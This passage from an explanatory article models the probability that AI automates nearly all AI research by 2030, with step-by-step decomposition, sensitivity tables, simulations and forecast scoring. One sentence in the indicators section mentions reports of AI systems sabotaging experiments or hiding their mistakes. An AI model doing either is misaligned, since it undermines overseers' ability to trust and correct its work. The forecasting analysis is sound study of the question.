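Chan and colleagues want governments to prepare ways to control the pace of automated research. Their options include safety conditions that research must meet to continue, limits on how much capabilities may increase in a given period, and procedures for pausing particular research workloads in data centres. Some of the co-authors work at companies that would have to obey these rules.

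The wording of the step raises its probability, because only one leading developer has to go ahead. If each of three developers had an independent 50 percent chance of holding back, at least one would go ahead 87.5 percent of the time. But their decisions aren't independent, since a law or a frightening incident would affect all three. A pause at one company should therefore lower the estimate much less than a pause that its rivals join.

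The length and timing of a pause matter too. A six-month pause would barely change the claim's probability if AI systems can do the research by 2027, but it would rule out the main route if they can first do it in December 2029. A pause that produces better safeguards might make later deployment more likely. The 0.75 allows for short pauses and for some risk of a long, shared one.

### Checking the total

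Dividing the capability step by year shows how the deadline affects the rest of the chain.

| AI can first do nearly all the research | Chance | Chance that the other four steps follow | Contribution |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| By the end of 2027 | 12% | 25% | 3.0% |
| In 2028 | 16% | 21% | 3.4% |
| In 2029 | 22% | 12% | 2.6% |
| **Total** | **50%** | **18%** | **9.0%** |

The 18 percent is the product of the last four central values. Suppose new evidence ruled out AI reaching the capability in 2027 or 2028, but the forecaster still gave 50 percent to AI reaching it by the end of 2029. The probability of the main route would then fall from 9 to 6 percent.

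A different decomposition starts from the outcome. A forecaster might give a 20 percent chance that the index rises by three years' worth within a twelve-month period before 2031, whatever the cause. Software alone might be enough in half of such accelerations, because developers will probably still be adding chips. That gives 10 percent instead of 14. To keep both the 14 and the 20, the forecaster would have to believe that software alone would be enough in 70 percent of these cases. If that seems too high, one of the two numbers has to change. Neither set of inputs is good enough to decide between the estimates, so a forecaster who publishes 14 percent should add that another method gave 10.

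The estimate depends heavily on recent evidence about AI. If capability stayed at its base rate of 2 percent, the main route would have a probability of only 0.4 percent. If the growth in time horizons multiplies the odds of capability by 10 instead of 50, capability rises to 17 percent and the main route to 3 percent. If it multiplies them by 200, capability rises to 80 percent and the main route to 14 percent. Someone who gives the whole claim 1 percent may therefore agree with every later step but doubt that tests of AI systems are much evidence about research.

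The 14 percent estimate falls between the medians of 8 and 20 percent in METR's pilot, but this is weak support because those medians are for a rather different event.

### Moving the inputs

In the next table, each step in turn moves from its low value to its high value while the others stay at their central values.

| Step | Main route at the low value | Main route at the high value |
| --- | --- | --- |
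| Capability | 5.4% | 12.6% |
| Bottlenecks | 5.4% | 12.6% |
| Returns | 6.8% | 12.0% |
| Deployment | 7.2% | 10.8% |
| Duration | 7.9% | 10.1% |

Capability and bottlenecks matter equally to this estimate, but research on AI has produced far more evidence about capability. The experiments with randomly chosen compute budgets that Ho and Whitfill propose would therefore improve the estimate more than another coding benchmark would.

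No single step moves the result as far as 2 or 32 percent, the extremes in the first table, which require all five steps to be low or all five to be high. A common way to find a more realistic range is to draw the inputs at random many times. Suppose each step takes its low value a quarter of the time, its central value half the time and its high value a quarter of the time. Five steps with three values each give only 243 combinations, few enough to calculate exactly instead of drawing at random.

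If the draws are independent, the main route has an average probability of 9 percent, and the middle 80 percent of results run from about 4 to 15 percent. All five steps are low only once in 1,024 draws. If all five steps instead move together in half of the draws, as they would if AI research were generally easier or harder to automate than people think, the average rises to 11 percent, and the middle 80 percent of results run from 2 to 32 percent.

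The average rises because multiplying high values together raises it more than multiplying low values together lowers it. But a forecaster shouldn't use the higher figure if the later probabilities already allow for what earlier successes would reveal, as they should in a conditional chain, because that would count the same effect twice. The central values here are meant to allow for it, so the estimate stays at 9 percent for the main route and 14 percent overall. The wide range still shows how far the estimate could reasonably move as people learn more.

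### A simulation in place of multiplication

A more ambitious method is to simulate the whole process. A computer draws a value for each uncertain quantity, such as how quickly time horizons double, then runs a set of equations forward and records what happens and when. After many runs, the probability of a claim is the share of runs in which it came true. A simulation can let better algorithms make up for a shortage of chips, instead of treating the two as separate requirements. The forecaster can also specify which quantities tend to be high together.

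The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) works this way. It comes from the group behind *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario of AI progress from 2025 through 2027. The model covers three stages:

1. **Coding.** The model extends METR's time-horizon trend until an AI system can replace a company's whole coding staff. It adjusts the trend for slower growth in compute and labour, for AI's own help with research, and for the possibility that each doubling gets easier.
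2. **Research taste.** AI systems become as good as the best human researcher at choosing research directions and learning from experiments. They can then do all the research on AI software.
3. **Intelligence explosion.** The systems keep improving themselves until they approach the limits of intelligence or the process fizzles out.

The results depend on whose guesses the model uses. With the guesses of Eli Lifland, one of its developers, AI goes from automated coding to superintelligence within a year in 26 percent of runs. In the median run, each doubling takes 20 percent longer than the last, so better research taste alone doesn't sustain an acceleration. In 38 percent of runs, the doublings get faster. That is close to the 30 percent that the central values above imply for returns and bottlenecks together, though the two tests differ.

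In his own forecast, Lifland raised the model's 26 percent to 30, partly because the model leaves out the automation of hardware research and production. He also moved the median date for automated coding from late 2030 to mid-2032, mainly to allow for unknown mistakes in the model and a possible shortage of data.

Someone who shares his view should give the capability step less than 50 percent, because it needs more than coding and has a deadline at the end of 2029. But he published those dates in December 2025. His colleague Daniel Kokotajlo calculated at the time that automated coding would arrive in 2030 under his own version if horizons doubled every four months, even if the doublings didn't get easier. Chan and colleagues now put the doubling time since 2024 at about three months.

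The model's history shows how much such forecasts depend on their equations. The version that accompanied *AI 2027*, described in *Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025), included an estimate of how much AI would speed up research on the way to full automation of coding. If AI multiplied the pace by 1.1 at the start and by 8.5 at the end, the multiplier halfway should have been 1.87, but an error in the code made it 3.06. The error moved the median date by about nine months.

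The December 2025 model put automated coding three to five years later than its predecessor did, and the AI Futures Project attributes more of its change of view to better modelling than to new evidence. For example, the older model left out the growing difficulty of finding new ideas and the need for compute to run experiments. Random sampling can't reveal such a mistake, because every run uses the same equations. A forecaster should therefore widen the range a simulation produces, as Lifland and Kokotajlo both did.

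In METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), Thomas Kwa criticises the new model for having 33 parameters, arguing that complicated models can be harder to understand and more sensitive to their assumptions. One parameter, which controls whether successive doublings of the time horizon get easier or harder, can move the predicted date of automated coding from 2028 to 2049. Kwa suspects that time horizons are too poorly defined to determine that parameter. He would rather use direct measures of how much AI helps researchers, and Kokotajlo agrees that these would be better if enough data existed.

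Kwa's alternative has eight parameters. Its main equation extends the growth equation from earlier:

d*S*/d*t* = (*L* / (1 − *f*))^*α* × *C*^*ζ* × *S*^(1 − *β*)

*S* is the efficiency of AI software, *L* is human labour, *C* is compute, and *f* is the share of research tasks that AI can do. People work only on the tasks AI can't do, so when AI can do 90 percent of all the tasks, each remaining task gets ten times as much human labour. The exponents *α* and *ζ* set how much labour and compute contribute, and *β* again measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. As effective compute grows, *f* rises along an S-shaped curve but never quite reaches 100 percent.

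Kwa samples the parameters from ranges he calls educated guesses and gets a median date in 2032 for AI doing 99 percent of the research. The date depends most on *β* and on how much effective compute has to grow to raise *f*. The model is easier to check than its rival but may still be inaccurate. Kwa spent about 15 hours on it and thinks it probably can't be tested on past data, because AI automated so little research before 2025.

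The five-step claim doesn't require AI to do 99 percent of the research, and 90 percent might be enough. At the midpoints of Kwa's ranges, AI could do about 37 percent of the research in January 2026, and effective compute was growing 13-fold a year. At that rate, the share reaches 90 percent around the start of 2029, a year before the deadline for the capability step. That is consistent with a probability of 50 percent or a little more for that step.

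Neither model predicts whether people will let AI do the research. Lifland and Jurkovic said their forecast assumed no slowdown by governments or companies. An analyst who takes a probability from such a simulation still has to multiply it by the probability that AI will be deployed to do the research.

### Revising the estimate

Suppose that, by the end of 2027, AI systems do better than human researchers on month-long, open-ended research projects, the indicator that participants in METR's pilot found informative. A forecaster might give this a 60 percent chance if AI will be able to do nearly all the research by the end of 2029, and a 15 percent chance if it won't. By Bayes' rule, the probability of the capability step after seeing the indicator is:

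(0.5 × 0.6) / (0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.15) = 0.8

If the other values stay the same, the probability of the main route rises to 14 percent and the overall estimate to 19 percent. If the indicator has not appeared by the end of 2027, the probability of the capability step falls to 32 percent and the overall estimate to 10 percent.

These numbers can be checked against each other. The forecaster expects to see the indicator with a probability of 37.5 percent, and the two revised estimates, weighted by how likely each is, have to average out at the present one:

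0.375 × 18.7% + 0.625 × 10.5% ≈ 13.6%

A forecaster who would raise the estimate a lot on good news and barely lower it on bad news has made a mistake, unless the good news was very unlikely. The 19 percent is probably a little low, because success in 2027 would also leave more time for the remaining steps.

Chan, Padarath and colleagues propose 14 metrics for tracking the automation of AI research, several of which are relevant to particular steps of the chain. The table's tests for bottlenecks and duration combine these metrics with evidence on how progress changes over time.

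| Step | What would raise it most | Why it could mislead |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Capability | AI systems working alone do as well as people working with AI, including at choosing which ideas to test. | Real research has vaguer goals than the tests. |
| Deployment | Companies let AI start large training runs without human approval, and spend a growing share of compute on running AI internally. | Written permissions may not match practice, and compute use also depends on customer demand. |
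| Returns | The compute needed for a given test score falls faster as AI does more of the research. | Larger training runs may have caused part of the gain. |
| Bottlenecks | Those gains continue while compute for experiments stays flat. | Outsiders may never see the figures, because companies consider them highly sensitive. |
| Duration | The best achievable scores keep rising quickly for several quarters. | Old scores can get cheaper to reach while the best score stays the same. |

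Some obvious indicators are less useful than they look. A shrinking research staff would suggest automation, but staff could also grow while research is being automated, because AI can make each researcher more valuable until it can do the whole job. Rising spending on compute relative to salaries could mean more automated research or just a more expensive training run. Reports of AI systems sabotaging experiments or hiding their mistakes matter for the deployment step, since they give companies and governments a reason to delay deployment or limit it.

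Most of the metrics measure automation that has already happened, so they may give little warning. The most important change can also barely show up in them. In Kwa's model, raising the automated share from 98 to 99 percent doubles the maximum speed-up, from 50-fold to 100-fold. The share could also be high for years without much acceleration if people still set the research direction and that limits everything else.

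Chan, Padarath and colleagues also point out that a company might understate its automation for fear of government intervention. They suggest that outside organisations check the results or collect the data themselves.

Kokotajlo expected that, in the year after December 2025, evidence would do little to settle how fast AI progresses after automation, and that arguments about how to model the process would matter more. If he is right, new data will mostly change the estimates for the first two steps, and the estimates for returns and bottlenecks will change little unless somebody runs the experiments.

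### Scoring the forecast

The Brier score, which Bosse and colleagues used for their language model, also works for a single forecast. The main alternative is the logarithmic score, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. A lower score is better under both methods.

| Forecast for the claim | Brier, if false | Brier, if true | Logarithmic, if false | Logarithmic, if true |
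| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3% | 0.001 | 0.941 | 0.03 | 3.51 |
| 14% | 0.020 | 0.740 | 0.15 | 1.97 |
| 40% | 0.160 | 0.360 | 0.51 | 0.92 |

With either score, forecasters do best on average by reporting the probability they believe. Someone who believes 14 percent expects a Brier score of 0.120 from reporting it, compared with 0.133 from reporting 3 percent and 0.188 from reporting 40 percent, where lower is better. The two scores differ most at the extremes. A forecaster who gives zero probability to something that happens gets a Brier score of 1 but an infinite logarithmic score. The harsher logarithmic penalty suits a subject where people are tempted to call things impossible.

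A single outcome can't show which forecaster was right. If one gives a claim a probability of 3 percent, another gives it 14 percent, and the claim turns out to be false, the first gets a better score. But the first had given that outcome a probability of 97 percent and the second 86 percent, a ratio of only 1.13, so the result is hardly any evidence that the first forecaster understood AI better.

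Scoring the steps separately is more informative. The capability step resolves at the end of 2029, a year before the whole claim. The logarithmic score suits a chain because the scores for the steps add up to the score for the whole. If all five steps happen, the 9 percent estimate for the main route gets a penalty of 2.41. Capability and bottlenecks contribute 0.69 each, returns 0.51, deployment 0.29 and duration 0.22, so the forecaster can see which doubts added most to the penalty. But the later steps can be scored only if the earlier ones happen, and the central values give an even chance that the chain stops at capability, leaving the other four estimates untested.

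So a forecaster also needs questions with earlier dates. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* gives Anthropic some credit for publicly predicting powerful AI by then, though it puts the chance of this at only about 6 percent. It also says the company should have defined the prediction more precisely and described what to expect before then. The forecaster in the example above has already made one earlier prediction, a 37.5 percent chance that AI does better than people on month-long research projects by the end of 2027.

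Questions about benchmark scores are convenient because they resolve early, but they don't test everyone's reasoning. As Epoch AI points out, some people expect human-level AI to take a long time because they think benchmarks are a poor guide to it, not because they expect scores to rise slowly. Rapid progress on benchmarks doesn't count against their view, so they should name some other early sign that would count against it.

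The most thorough attempt to grade an early forecast of this kind is the AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026). In AXRP's podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland says the scenario's writers wanted it to be as plausible as possible for its level of detail, and accepted that the detail made it less likely to be true. *AI 2027* describes one future and doesn't give a probability for each event, so nobody can compute a Brier score for it. The grading report instead compares the speed of events with the speed in the scenario. Progress on the quantitative measures was about 65 percent as fast as predicted.

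At that pace, an event the scenario placed in April 2027, two years after its publication, would take just over three years and happen in spring 2028. *AI 2027* has been too fast so far, but much closer than a forecast of little change would have been. However, the group graded its own work, and the average combines very different results. One of the graders explained in an exchange on Second Thoughts that the 80 percent figure for AI companies' finances combined valuations with revenue, and that revenue was ahead of the scenario.

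The hardest item to grade was how much AI speeds up AI research. The AI Futures Project now thinks its estimate for early 2025 was too high, because it made the estimate before METR published a study in which AI tools slowed programmers down. Its estimate for late 2025 is about what it had originally believed for early 2025. Suppose a forecaster thought AI was speeding up research by 10 percent and predicted 20 percent a year later, but the true figures were 0 and 10 percent. The gain was as large as predicted, but measured from the forecaster's starting estimate of 10 percent, there was no progress. A forecaster should therefore record both the starting estimate and the prediction, and grade them separately.

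The grading also covers only the part of the scenario set in 2025, before AI does most of the research and the intelligence explosion begins. A score of 65 percent is therefore evidence about the capability step, but it provides very little evidence about returns, bottlenecks or duration.
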